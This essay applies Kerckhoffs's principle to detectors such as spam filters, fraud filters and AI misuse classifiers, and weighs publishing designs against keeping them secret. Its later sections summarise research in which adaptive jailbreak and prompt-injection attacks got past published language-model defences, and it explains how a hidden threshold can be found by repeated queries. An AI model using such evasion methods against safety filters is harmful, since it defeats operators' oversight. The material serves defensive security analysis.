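# What a detection system can disclose: Kerckhoffs's principle, secret keys and hazardous information

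## Kerckhoffs's principle and the parts of a detection system

A detection system, or detector, examines an item or an event and either flags it or passes it. Mail providers run spam filters, banks run fraud filters, and companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests. AI developers run classifiers to detect misuse of their models, and watermark detectors to find a hidden statistical mark in machine-made text or images. People who want to get past these systems usually try evasion, which means changing a forbidden item until the detector passes it. Detectors that look for a mark also face forgery, which means making an item that the detector wrongly accepts as carrying the mark. An operator therefore has to decide how much to publish, knowing that evaders will read the same documents as customers, researchers and regulators.

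Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates from 1883, holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A key is a small secret, drawn at random, that its owner can replace if it leaks and that nobody can work out by using the system. The design consists of the parts that are the same in every installation and slow to change, such as the algorithm, the architecture and the procedures. People in computer security call reliance on a secret design "security by obscurity", usually as a criticism, but they disagree about what the principle implies for detectors. Some want operators to publish the design, some want the details of the detector kept secret, and some would withhold certain information because it is dangerous in itself, however good the design is.

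### The military origin

Auguste Kerckhoffs was a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris. He wrote at a time when, as Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, an encyclopedia entry, explains, the main goal of cryptographers was a secure telegraph. Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, an article for a French army journal, began by separating two situations. A few people who exchange letters for a short while can get by with any number of ingenious tricks. The commanders of an army need one method that will serve indefinitely. They cannot change their conventions whenever they like, and they must not carry any object or paper that would help the enemy read a captured dispatch. For the army's case he set six requirements:

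1. The system must be indecipherable in practice, if not mathematically.
2. It must not depend on secrecy, and its fall into enemy hands must cause no inconvenience.
3. The correspondents must be able to pass on and remember the key without written notes, and to change it at will.
4. It must work over the telegraph.
5. One person must be able to carry and operate it.
6. It must be easy to use, with no mental strain and no long series of rules.

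The second requirement is what people now mean by Kerckhoffs's principle. By "secrecy" he meant the secrecy of the system's material part, its tables, dictionaries and mechanical devices, and he expressly excluded the key. He objected to such secrecy because the enemy could capture the system, not because he suspected traitors. If too many people hold a secret system, the enemy may capture it whenever one of them goes into battle, so in practice an army can trust it only to its commanders-in-chief. On that ground alone he would have scrapped the code dictionary that the French army was using. He also cited a case from the Napoleonic war in Spain, where a Spaniard stole Marshal Suchet's cipher and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lérida.

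The third requirement matters almost as much for detectors. Gantmann and Akhawe point out in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that readers often forget the requirement's clause about replacing the key. Kerckhoffs thought the ability to change keys was essential, but he called it a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on in the confusion of a long campaign. Even if an owner could replace a secret in theory, it may stay in use for years. Petitcolas reads the second and third requirements together as a general rule that security systems should have few secrets and make them easy to replace, because every secret is a place where the system can break.

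### What the designer has to assume

Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, gave the principle its mathematical form in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). The paper defines a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations $T_1, \dots, T_m$, each with a probability of being the one in use. The key is the index $i$, and the sender turns a message $M$ into a cryptogram $E = T_i M$. Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning that the enemy knows the whole family and all the probabilities, but not which $i$ was chosen. A family with only one member therefore gives no secrecy, because the enemy can apply the inverse.

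Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not know which system they face. One answer was to count that ignorance as part of the key. If the enemy cannot tell whether the sender used a substitution, a transposition or a Vigenère cipher, the choice among the three is one more thing to guess, but it adds little to the key. Three equally likely types multiply the possibilities by 3, or about 1.6 bits (each bit is a doubling), whereas the choice of alphabet in a simple substitution cipher multiplies them by 26!, about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, or 88 bits. For an entirely new system, which the enemy could not have put on any list, Shannon argued that assuming the enemy knows the system is pessimistic and therefore safe, and that it is realistic in the long run because a designer must expect the enemy to find the system out eventually.

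Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder extended the idea from ciphers to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They list "open design" among eight principles for protection mechanisms (page reproduced for a university course in Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017). The design should not be secret, and protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to keep secret than the design. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this separation lets many reviewers examine the mechanism without compromising it, and lets sceptical users check that the system is adequate for their purpose. They also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

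A footnote on the same page says that people used to military security generally accepted that a mechanism should not depend on the attacker's ignorance. Some of them would still have kept the design secret, because secrecy makes breaking in harder and especially increases the risk of getting caught. Their view is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist, made this point in June 2009 in the *Risks Digest*, an online forum, and the wiki article *Kerckhoffs' Principle* quotes him at length. He wrote that Kerckhoffs said neither "publish everything" nor "keep everything secret". Designers should assume that their opponents know the system in detail and should not rely on its secrecy, but once they have made that assumption, there is nothing wrong with also trying to keep the system secret as one more hurdle. His example was the German Enigma machine, which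 took the British longer to break because they did not know the fixed wiring between the keyboard and the rotors.

Two months earlier, Bellovin had told the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2009) that, according to someone at the US National Security Agency, the agency designed all its equipment as if serial number 1 of each new device went straight to the Kremlin. The agency still did not publish its designs. In the same message, he wrote that open source and open standards were among the ways to meet Kerckhoffs's standard, but were neither the only ways nor sufficient. He gave WEP, a failed encryption standard for wireless networks, as the glaring counterexample.

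Bellovin is right about the second requirement, but his remark is a little too neutral as a summary of the whole article. Kerckhoffs went on to urge the War Ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly, that pupils could describe to anyone, and that neighbouring countries could copy. He reasoned partly that officers who had learned to break ciphers would stop making the mistakes that reveal keys. This recommendation to publish needs its own argument, because the second requirement is only that the system stay secure if the enemy learns how it works.

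### The parts of a detector

For a cipher the line between design and key is fairly clean. A detector has more parts, and a spam filter is a convenient one to take apart. The simplest learned version, which Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, describe in general form, computes

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \text{sign}(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + b).$$

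Here $\mathbf{x}$ lists the features of the message (such as which words it contains), $\mathbf{w}$ holds one weight per feature, and $b$ is an offset. Training on old mail determines $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$. If the result is positive, the filter marks the message as spam.

In an invented example, a filter gives "cheap" a weight of 1.5, "pills" 2.0 and "meeting" −1.2, with an offset of −2.5. A message with "cheap" and "pills" adds up to 1.5 + 2.0 − 2.5 = 1.0, and the filter flags it. If the spammer writes "che4p", a misspelling that Biggio and colleagues use as their example, the filter no longer counts the weight for "cheap", so the sum falls to −0.5 and the message passes. The message also passes if the spammer keeps the original spelling and adds "meeting", which lowers the sum to −0.2. Many filters convert the sum into a score between 0 and 1 and flag everything above a threshold, which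 lets the operator adjust the strictness without retraining. A working service has many parts besides this core, and its operator could publish or withhold each part separately.

| Part | In the spam filter | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | The rule that adds up weights and compares the result with a cut-off | Engineers rebuild the filter |
| Input features | The words, links and sender details that enter the sum | Engineers add or drop features, then retrain |
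| Trained parameters | The weight of each word, and the offset | The operator retrains on newer mail |
| Thresholds | The score above which a message goes to the junk folder | Someone edits a setting |
| Reference list | Stored examples of known spam, for direct comparison | Staff add entries as new spam arrives |
| Random draws | A random choice of which messages get an extra check | The system draws again for each message |
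| Monitoring and response procedures | How staff notice a new campaign, and when they block a sender | Managers decide |
| Measured error rates | The share of spam that gets through, and of honest mail that lands in junk | Staff measure again |
| Known failures | Tricks that work at the moment, such as "che4p" | Engineers repair them, one by one |

The algorithm and the procedures are part of the design. Error rates and known failures are facts about the filter rather than parts of it, but an operator still has to decide whether to release them. The trained parameters, the thresholds and the reference list are harder to classify. They are somewhat like keys because an operator can change them more quickly than the algorithm, but they aren't chosen at random. The weights reflect what spam looks like, so a spammer who trains a filter on similar mail can expect to get similar weights without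 stealing the originals.

The reference list is perhaps the nearest thing in a modern detector to the code dictionary that Kerckhoffs wanted to scrap, a bulky object that has to be present wherever the system runs. It also has a limit of its own: as Biggio and colleagues note, a detector that works by matching stored signatures catches only what matches, and attackers learned to get by with minor variations. (In some fields, DNA screening among them, the entries on the list can themselves be dangerous to hand out, which is not a problem that ciphers have.)

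### How much the attacker knows

Researchers who test detectors have to state which of these parts they assume the attacker has. Much of the vocabulary comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning system err. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual levels. A white-box attacker has complete knowledge of the model and its parameters, including every weight in the case of the spam filter. A black-box attacker has no knowledge of the model itself but may have some access to it or to its training data. Studies differ in how many queries the attacker gets, whether the answers include the predicted probability or only the verdict, and whether the attacker has the training data. Query access, the ability to submit items and see the answers, is hard to deny to spammers because they can open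 a mailbox with the provider and see where their own messages land.

A "zero-knowledge" attacker, who is not aware that the defence exists, is also possible. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying this one, since resisting an attacker who is not trying to beat the defence is a bare minimum. They want tests to include an informed attacker, who knows the defence's design and adapts to it. Their general rule is Kerckhoffs's principle: assume the attacker has complete knowledge of the defence's inner workings, and do not suppose that the algorithm can stay secret, even in a black-box test. A defence that is robust against a white-box attacker is also robust against a black-box attacker, but the reverse does not hold.

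They illustrate the reverse with gradient masking. Many attacks use the model's gradients, which show how the output would move if the input changed slightly, and some defences make these gradients useless to the attacker. Standard attacks then fail and the defence looks strong, but the inputs that fool the model still exist. An attacker who knows about the defence can recover the gradients by submitting inputs and recording the labels, or can switch to a different loss function.

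This rule is stricter than Shannon's in one respect. Shannon's enemy knows the family of transformations but not the key, whereas a white-box attacker on a typical detector knows the whole system. A filter with no random element is, in Shannon's terms, a family with a single member, so anyone with a copy can compute every verdict privately and keep editing a message until it passes.

### Which secrets are legitimate

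Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may still keep a small amount of information secret, provided that the defender justifies it and the secret generally satisfies two conditions. It must be easy to replace, meaning that an efficient procedure can generate a new one after a leak. It must also be nonextractable, meaning that an attacker who may query the system should not be able to learn anything about the secret from the answers. The first condition repeats Kerckhoffs's third requirement. The second is not among his six requirements, and it is usually harder for detectors to meet.

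Their two examples show the difference. In one, the defence draws fresh randomness each time it classifies an input. The attacker may know the distribution of the draws, but past draws don't help predict the next one, so the randomness is a proper secret. In the other, the defence adds the same random vector to the model's output after every classification. An attacker who knows the model can compute its original output and subtract that from what the system returns. Suppose the model gives 0.73 for "spam" and 0.27 for "honest", and the system returns 0.78 and 0.25. The attacker learns from this one query that the hidden vector is (0.05, −0.02). Both secrets are random and easy to replace, but an attacker could find a replacement for the fixed vector with one query too.

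A secret that passes both conditions is legitimate, but that does not make the defence work. For example, a spam filter might draw a new threshold between 0.5 and 0.7 for each message. No number of queries will reveal the next draw, so the secret is legitimate, but a spammer who knows the range can evade the filter by writing messages that score 0.49. Some detectors, including certain watermark detectors, do better because they hold a cryptographic key, but most of the parts in the table above have no obvious place for one.

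### Why a threshold is not a key

A detector's hidden setting can be much easier to find than a cipher's key. Suppose a spam filter gives every message a score from 0 to 1 that senders can see, and only the threshold is hidden. A spammer writes a message that scores 0.5. It passes, so the threshold lies above 0.5. A message at 0.75 goes to junk, so the threshold lies between 0.5 and 0.75. The spammer next tests a message at 0.625. Each result halves the interval, so after 10 tests it is 1/1,024 wide (2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024), and the spammer knows the threshold to about one part in a thousand. Another 10 tests would narrow that to about one part in a million.

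Suppose a cipher has a 128-bit key and no attack on it is better than guessing. An attacker has to try about half of the 2<sup>128</sup> possible keys on average, which is 2<sup>127</sup>, or roughly 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>. At a trillion guesses a second, this takes about five billion billion years. The spammer's search is much shorter because a wrong guess at the threshold eliminates half of the remaining values, whereas a wrong key eliminates only itself and gives no hint about the others. The spammer can therefore double the precision of the threshold estimate with one more message, but each bit added to the key doubles the codebreaker's work.

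CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton, gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than algorithms, and both count against keeping a threshold secret. The first is that owners can use different keys at different times and places, so a leak does only local damage. A threshold can't vary nearly as much, because the operator chose it to balance missed spam against lost mail, and at 0.05 the filter would throw away most of what people want to read. The second is that we know how much work it takes to guess a random key. We also know this for the threshold, which an attacker can find with only 10 messages.

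This weakness is hard to remove because it follows from what detectors are for. A good cipher scrambles its input so thoroughly that two nearly identical messages, or two nearly identical keys, give unrelated results. A spam filter has to do roughly the opposite and treat a new message like the similar ones it has already seen. This lets it catch new spam, but it also lets a spammer approach the filter's boundary through a series of small changes. Someone attacking a cipher wants the key or the message, whereas a spammer only needs one of a great many possible versions of the advertisement to arrive, and can manage that without locating the boundary.

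The figure of 10 answers depends on the score being visible. If the operator shows only the verdict, the spammer has to find out by trial how far each edit moves the message, which takes more queries, perhaps many more if the features are numerous or hard to guess. An operator can also limit how many messages one account may send. Measures like these make the attack harder, but how much harder depends on the particular detector and cannot be calculated from a formula the way it can for a 128-bit key.

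## The case for publishing the design

People who want operators to publish their designs can accept that secrecy sometimes slows attackers down. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) ask what AI developers can learn from the long argument over openness in computer security. They favour openness but concede, much as Bellovin did, that hiding the design of a well-built system may make it harder to break. They object to relying on that difficulty, and they argue that secrecy tends to make systems worse over the years because of how it affects their owners and the people who might have tested them. Comparing two identical systems, one with a published design and one without, would miss those effects.

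### Scrutiny, neglect and leaks

An owner can run a detector for years without finding a serious flaw in it. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. Attackers don't choose their inputs at random, so a flaw that ordinary use never exposes can still be easy to exploit. The owner needs people who are trying to make the system fail, and there are more of them outside any one company than inside it. Programmers call this idea Linus's law, which says that if enough people look at a system, every bug will be easy for someone to find.

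Computer security has built institutions around this idea. Companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report flaws, academic conferences publish papers that describe attacks, and the US standards agency NIST runs competitions for new cryptographic methods that require a full public description of every candidate. Hall and colleagues mention a case where this openness helped. Researchers broke a scheme called SIDH, and their attack also worked on SIKE, a leading candidate for a standard meant to withstand quantum computers, before SIKE became a standard. Openness also helped a detector when outsiders found a flaw in the published code of SecureDNA, a DNA screening system. However, few security researchers want to announce every flaw immediately. Under the usual practice, coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the owner privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes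 the flaw so that users can protect themselves and other designers can avoid the same mistake.

Secrecy also spares owners embarrassment, which gives them less reason to fix flaws. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier, who recalled in 2004 that before researchers routinely published software bugs, companies denied that the bugs existed and didn't bother to fix them, while customers bought the products believing them secure. The paper cites recent research suggesting that such behaviour is still not rare. Neglect is particularly easy to overlook in a detector, because its own records show a missed item only as one that passed.

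Designs also leak through former employees, and patient outsiders can work them out from a copy of the software. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (Kohnfelder and Shostack, 2025) gives the extreme example of Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz. Iran presumably worked hard to hide the facility's operational details, yet somebody learned enough to build Stuxnet, the malicious program that attacked it. The paper concludes that dedicated attackers work out for themselves how to attack a system. This is convincing for attackers with a government's resources but less so for a spammer, who may move on to an easier target. The risk of a leak supports only Kerckhoffs's second requirement, that a design should survive disclosure, and does not show that the owner should publish it.

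The case for publishing therefore has to rest mainly on scrutiny, which depends on somebody looking. Hall and colleagues cite Schneier's warning that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers promptly fix what they find. Kohnfelder and Shostack, both software security specialists, are blunter and write of the "failure" of the many-eyes argument. They suggest that a reader of unfamiliar code has to reconstruct what its developers were defending against, then check whether that makes sense, before looking for bugs.

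### Published threat models

They propose publishing the threat model, which would save the reader this work. A threat model is the engineers' record of what they are building, what could go wrong, what they have done about it, and how well they think they did. For a spam filter, the engineers might list misspelt words and hijacked accounts as threats, describe the protection against each, and acknowledge that the filter does nothing about telephone fraud. Customers could then see whether the filter covers the threats that matter to them, and add other protections where it doesn't.

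Kohnfelder and Shostack found several organisations that already publish something like a threat model, such as the document on risks and mitigations for the COVID exposure notification system that Apple and Google built in 2020. Many objections to that project concerned designs that the critics had imagined, and the document let them discuss the real one. Publishing can take little extra work where a threat model already exists, as it does for makers of medical devices, who have to give one to US regulators. Kohnfelder and Shostack also expect the law to encourage publication. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require many products to include a security risk assessment in their technical documentation, which they read as tantamount to requiring published threat models from late 2027. That reading seems a little generous, because technical documentation is not necessarily public.

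Kohnfelder and Shostack argue that a threat model is abstract enough that, if publishing it would help an attacker, it has probably exposed a real vulnerability, which the owner should repair instead of hiding. They report meeting a real conflict between disclosure and security in only one situation, where a company had shipped a product before anyone modelled the threats and could not remove a weakness without breaking compatibility with older versions. Even then, they think customers should know about the weakness so they can prioritize upgrading.

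Kohnfelder and Shostack would let a company redact names, internal links and trade secrets. It could also write that a secret method X defends against threat Y, leaving customers to decide whether that is enough. They know of no secure product for which such redaction would be insufficient. Their hardest case is banknotes, which contain details that help the printers recognise forgeries and that few other people know, though their existence is common knowledge. The secrecy is acceptable to them because it adds a layer to a design that is believed to be secure without it. For example, the makers of the special paper sell each currency's paper to only a few customers, so a forger who knew everything about the paper would still struggle to get any. Kohnfelder and Shostack rate sharing threat models under confidentiality agreements as better than nothing, but it would forgo public discussion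 and make it harder for prospective buyers to compare products.

In their position paper, Kohnfelder and Shostack offer examples and experience, and leave measuring the benefits to later work. They acknowledge that publishing anything about a product may help attackers a little, and that a published threat model makes missing or weak protections easier to find and exploit. Their main reply assumes that the owner can repair what the document exposes. That is often true of software, but the spam filter's threat model includes misspelt words, a weakness that can't be completely repaired. Publishing that entry does little harm, because every spammer already knows that misspelling is an option. Publishing a list of the misspellings that currently get through would do more harm, but Kohnfelder and Shostack don't ask for that, since threat models describe designs and their protections. Their argument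 is therefore a good reason to publish the design, but it gives only weak support for publishing known failures.

### Good hackers, bad hackers and the cost of looking

Until recently, the security community's preference for openness rested mostly on experience and anecdote. Park and Park set out to give it a theoretical basis. They describe a game in which hackers look for flaws in systems, and the first to find a flaw in a system "wins" it. Good hackers report the flaw so the owner can repair it, while bad hackers exploit or sell it. Park and Park call one system more secure than another if a good hacker is more likely to win it and a bad hacker is less likely to.

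Hackers differ in skill, which has the same distribution among good and bad ones. If $n$ hackers examine the same system, hacker $i$ with skill $s_i$ wins with probability

$$p_i = \frac{w(s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(s_j)},$$

where $w$ is a weight that rises with skill. If two hackers with weights 3 and 1 examine a system, the first wins with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/4. A third hacker with weight 4 would cut those chances to 3/8 and 1/8. A crowded system is therefore less attractive.

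In the simplest version there are two hackers and two systems, which are identical except that examining the open one is free and examining the closed one costs $k$. Each hacker may examine only one. A win is worth $V_B$ to a bad hacker and a smaller amount $V_G$ to a good one, because selling or exploiting a flaw usually pays much better than reporting it. A hacker for whom a win is worth $V$ compares $V p^O$, the expected reward from the open system, with $V p^C - k$, the expected reward from the closed one after paying to examine it. The closed system is the better choice when

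$$p^C - p^O > \frac{k}{V}.$$

Suppose $k$ is 2, $V_B$ is 10 and $V_G$ is 4. The bad hacker prefers the closed system if it raises the chance of winning by more than 0.2, but the good hacker only if it raises that chance by more than 0.5. If the closed system is less crowded and raises the chance by 0.3, the bad hacker chooses it and the good hacker stays with the open system.

The whole argument rests on this selection effect. The effort of examining a closed system deters both kinds of hacker, but it deters the good ones more because they have less to gain. Park and Park prove that if $V_B$ is at least $2k$, then when there is a winner, it is more likely to be a bad hacker in a closed system than in an open one. If examining the closed system takes more effort than this condition allows, both hackers may examine only the open one, so secrecy can work in the model if it is strong enough.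 Park and Park think such strong secrecy is unrealistic, given how long researchers have been finding flaws in proprietary products.

The general version has any number of systems, each with its own value and cost, and a random number of hackers with mean $\lambda$. Each hacker has a level of motivation $z$, and a win is worth $z$ times the value of the system. Bad hackers tend to be more motivated, meaning that a larger share of them than of good hackers exceeds any given level of $z$. Whether a hacker is good or bad doesn't directly affect which system they choose. With one open and one closed system, hackers of a given skill either all choose the open one or split at a cutoff level of motivation, with the more motivated choosing the closed one.

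The effect can be strong. Park and Park assume in their calculations that a fifth of hackers are bad. In one of their cases, motivation follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 for bad hackers and 1 for good ones. If the cutoff is 3 at every skill level, about 4.5 of 20 bad hackers exceed it (20 × e<sup>−3/2</sup>), as do about 4.0 of 80 good hackers (80 × e<sup>−3</sup>). The group examining the closed system is then about 53% bad, and the group examining the open one about 17% bad. The same percentages apply to the winners, since winning depends on skill and not on ethics.

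The main theorem covers every equilibrium, meaning every pattern of choices in which no hacker would gain by switching. Let $\beta$ be the share of bad hackers in the population. Whenever closed systems attract anyone, bad hackers win more than a share $\beta$ of the total value won in closed systems and less than a share $\beta$ of the value won in open ones. This result doesn't cover systems that nobody wins, so a closed system could still be safer overall if hackers often overlooked it. The rest of the theorem rules that out when there are enough hackers and very high motivation is sufficiently rarer among the good ones. Under those conditions, a good hacker is more likely to win any open system than any closed one, and the reverse is true for a bad hacker. The number of hackers matters because a system is less likely to be overlooked when there are more of them. If an average of five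 hackers examine a system, the chance that nobody does is below 0.7%.

How many hackers this takes depends on how different the two groups are. If bad hackers are on average twice as motivated as good ones, Park and Park find that 6 to 28 hackers are enough, depending on the calculation. If the average motivations are 2 and 1.9, the range is 15 to 4,303. These are upper bounds, which Park and Park consider very conservative.

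### Which assumptions carry over to detectors

The proof requires that examining an open system take no effort for at least some good hackers, however few. Park and Park acknowledge that if it takes everyone even a little effort, then as the number of hackers grows without limit, only extremely motivated ones examine any system, and the mix of good and bad hackers becomes the same for every system. They expect their result to hold for realistic numbers of hackers and give arguments for this, but no proof. Their example of effortless examination is someone finding a flaw by accident, which is common enough in software. But people can also find flaws in closed products by accident, and the model assumes that examining those takes everyone the full effort.

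In Park and Park's model, "open" covers not only a published design but also promises not to sue researchers and payments to those who report flaws, since these also lower the cost of examining a system. An operator can do both without publishing anything. In the model, examining a system costs good and bad hackers the same. If an operator gave the details of a closed system only to vetted researchers, the cost would fall for good hackers only, and the selection effect would reverse. The theorem compares open systems with systems closed to everybody, so it does not show that full publication is better than this arrangement.

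A more serious difficulty for detectors is that Park and Park model only the race to find a flaw, not what happens afterwards. Who finds a flaw first matters because a good hacker who does so gets it repaired. Park and Park note that AI tools now find flaws faster than developers can repair them, and that good hackers may lose motivation as a result, which would strengthen the selection effect. That may be right about who finds a flaw first, but a good hacker's report protects nobody if it doesn't lead to a repair. They also suggest treating a long search as a series of races that continue until the hackers have found all the flaws in a system. This assumes that the number of flaws is limited, whereas a spammer can switch to "ch3ap" once a spam filter's engineers have dealt with "che4p".

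The model's result depends heavily on whether weaknesses can be repaired. Suppose that a detector's weakness has no patch and that anyone who examines the detector finds a way through. Nobody gains by being first, and good hackers' reports change nothing. Bad hackers can attack the open detector at no cost, and they attack the closed one if their reward exceeds the cost of examining it. With the same motivations as before, a system value of 1 and a cost of 1, about 12 of the 20 bad hackers (20 × e<sup>−1/2</sup>) would still find the closed detector worth attacking, compared with all 20 for the open one. This reverses the earlier result, because secrecy now reduces the number of successful attackers, although it deters only the least motivated.

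Real detectors have weaknesses of both kinds. Programming errors, badly chosen settings and procedures that staff don't follow can all be fixed, so Park and Park's argument applies to them fairly directly. The overlap between forbidden and permitted items can't be fixed. Hall and colleagues make a similar point about the metrics that AI systems optimise. They argue that people will game a measure once they know it decides an outcome, so disclosing the full details of a system can make it less useful. They know of no good analogue in security research, although economists and computer scientists study the problem as strategic classification. They also report Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison for AI than computer security, mainly because vulnerabilities are hard to fix in both AI and biosecurity.

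Scrutiny can be useful even when the flaws it finds can't be fixed. Hall and colleagues' case study of anonymised data is an example, though they use it to make a broader point about transparency. Organisations once released census records and people's Netflix histories with the names removed, assuming that nobody could then identify the people in them. From the late 1990s, researchers repeatedly showed that they could. No technique they examined gave perfect anonymity, and nobody could take back the data that was already public. But the attacks persuaded organisations to release less, and other researchers developed differential privacy, a mathematical framework for calculating certain risks of re-identification in advance.

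Banks and regulators that know how easily people can evade a fraud detector can decide how far to rely on it. But for this they need to know how often evasion succeeds and how much effort it takes, and an operator can publish both without explaining how to evade the detector.

### What happened when informed attackers tested published defences

Machine-learning researchers have been publishing defences, and breaking each other's, for about a decade. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, took ten methods for detecting adversarial examples from seven recent papers and broke them all by designing attacks for each detector. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) reports that at least five of the ten had worked well against attackers who did not know about them, and that Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild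 seven of the methods because the inventors had released no code. They managed this from written descriptions, but it took a great deal of work.

The following year Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of the gradient masking described earlier, and that the researchers got around those seven with attacks adapted to them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then circumvented thirteen more in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). This third result is perhaps the best evidence for outside scrutiny, because the inventors of these defences had already tried to test them against attackers who adapt, and still missed what outsiders found. No single strategy would have worked against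 all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that testers have to tailor the attack carefully to each defence.

In the largest recent re-test, *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences for language models against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get harmful output from a model, and in a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues tuned their attacks to each defence, put no tight limit on computing power, and held a competition with over 500 human participants. They got past all twelve defences, with success rates above 90% for most. MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, had let through 2% of the attacks in a standard test set but let through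 96% of theirs. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

Several other studies had similar results. Earlier in 2025, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues bypassed each of eight defences against injected instructions more than half the time. Nasr and colleagues say the defences' inventors got good results because they tested against fixed collections of old attacks, which a defence can adapt to without getting better at stopping new ones. They add that no experiment can prove a defence robust, because testers can only try hard to break it and fail. They published their own methods despite the risk of misuse, arguing that without strong public tests developers would keep deploying defences that only look secure.

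The weak and strong tests in this record differed in effort and feedback as well as in knowledge of the design, so the record does not prove that secret designs are useless. An attacker who keeps trying and learns from each answer can do a great deal without reading anything about the defence. Nasr and colleagues report two results that help separate these factors.

One study tested an automated attack against four detectors used as filters on a model's input or output, including Model Armor, a proprietary detector from Google. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against Model Armor and two of the others, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Keeping the design proprietary does not seem to have helped Model Armor much. But the attacker saw each detector's confidence score and verdict after every attempt, which a real operator might not reveal.

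The other result comes closer to measuring what secrecy is worth. MELON is a detector that depends partly on the attacker not knowing a hidden prompt. The automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without any explicit knowledge of MELON, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the paper and the code. MELON was therefore failing badly even while its design was secret, but secrecy accounted for most of the attacks it did stop, since the attacker's failure rate fell from 24% to 5% once the design was known. This is one detector protecting one model, so the exact figures may not generalise, but they suggest that a secret design can help a defender and still be far too weak to rely on.

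*TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a layered defence for systems in which a language model answers from retrieved documents. The paper specifies the first layer's detectors in full, including their fixed thresholds, and reports that an attacker who has only read the specification can defeat them. Withholding the thresholds would have made this harder, though perhaps not for long if the attacker could see scores and find the thresholds by binary search.

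Some defences have held up better. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), automated attackers adapted over campaigns of up to 500 rounds. Every defence that relied on the model's own behaviour eventually failed, the strongest after 247 to 277 rounds, but a filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The attackers had no inside knowledge, so the result does not show how the filter would fare against someone who had read its code. Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that holds whatever the attacker knows. However, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, they need much more computation, and the guarantee typically covers only small changes to an image, while some larger changes are still invisible to people.

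This record supports the rule that testers should know the design, and it suggests that some of them should be people who did not build it. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers the details of every defence in the system, and that academics release their code and make their defences easy to query. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) follows a similar rule. It reports only results from an adversary that knows the defence, and it names the one defence for which its budget did not allow this. A company can meet the first recommendation by briefing a few testers in confidence. Publication also allows testing by people the company would not have chosen, and the thirteen defences from 2020 suggest that these may be the people who find what the inventors missed.

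Outsiders may also need to see how the operator ran the tests. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes an error in evaluating safeguards for language models. The error concerns what the defence is allowed to read during scoring, so a better attack would not reveal it. With the same attack, prompts, defence and judge, the defence's benefit was statistically significant in either three of four cases or none, depending only on which text the evaluators put in one internal slot. To notice such an error, a reader needs the details of the evaluation as well as the design of the defence.

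## The case for keeping detector details secret

Supporters of secrecy start with cases where outside scrutiny helps least because the operator can't fix what reviewers find. Suppose a bank's fraud filter holds any card payment above $500 at a shop where the customer has never bought anything. A thief who knows the rule can avoid it by spending $490 at a time. The filter misses these payments even though it is working as designed, so a reviewer would have no bug to report.

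Someone who knows what a detector flags can stay just outside that boundary, usually with little loss. If a bank flags purchases over $500, a thief who knows the limit can spend $490. Lowering the limit to $400 would cost the thief another $90 or so per purchase, but it wouldn't prevent evasion and would hold up many more honest customers. Publishing the limit would help clumsy thieves most, because a skilled one may find it anyway. On Bellovin's reading of Kerckhoffs's principle, the bank can design the filter as if thieves knew the limit and still keep it secret. The detector MELON performed somewhat better while its design was secret, though still badly.

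### What attackers learn from each attempt

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton administration, tried to work out when secrecy helps and when openness does. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft of his model, compares two ways of guarding a path. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first trespasser, but the others see him fall and walk round it. A hidden camera keeps working because the trespassers never find out they were filmed.

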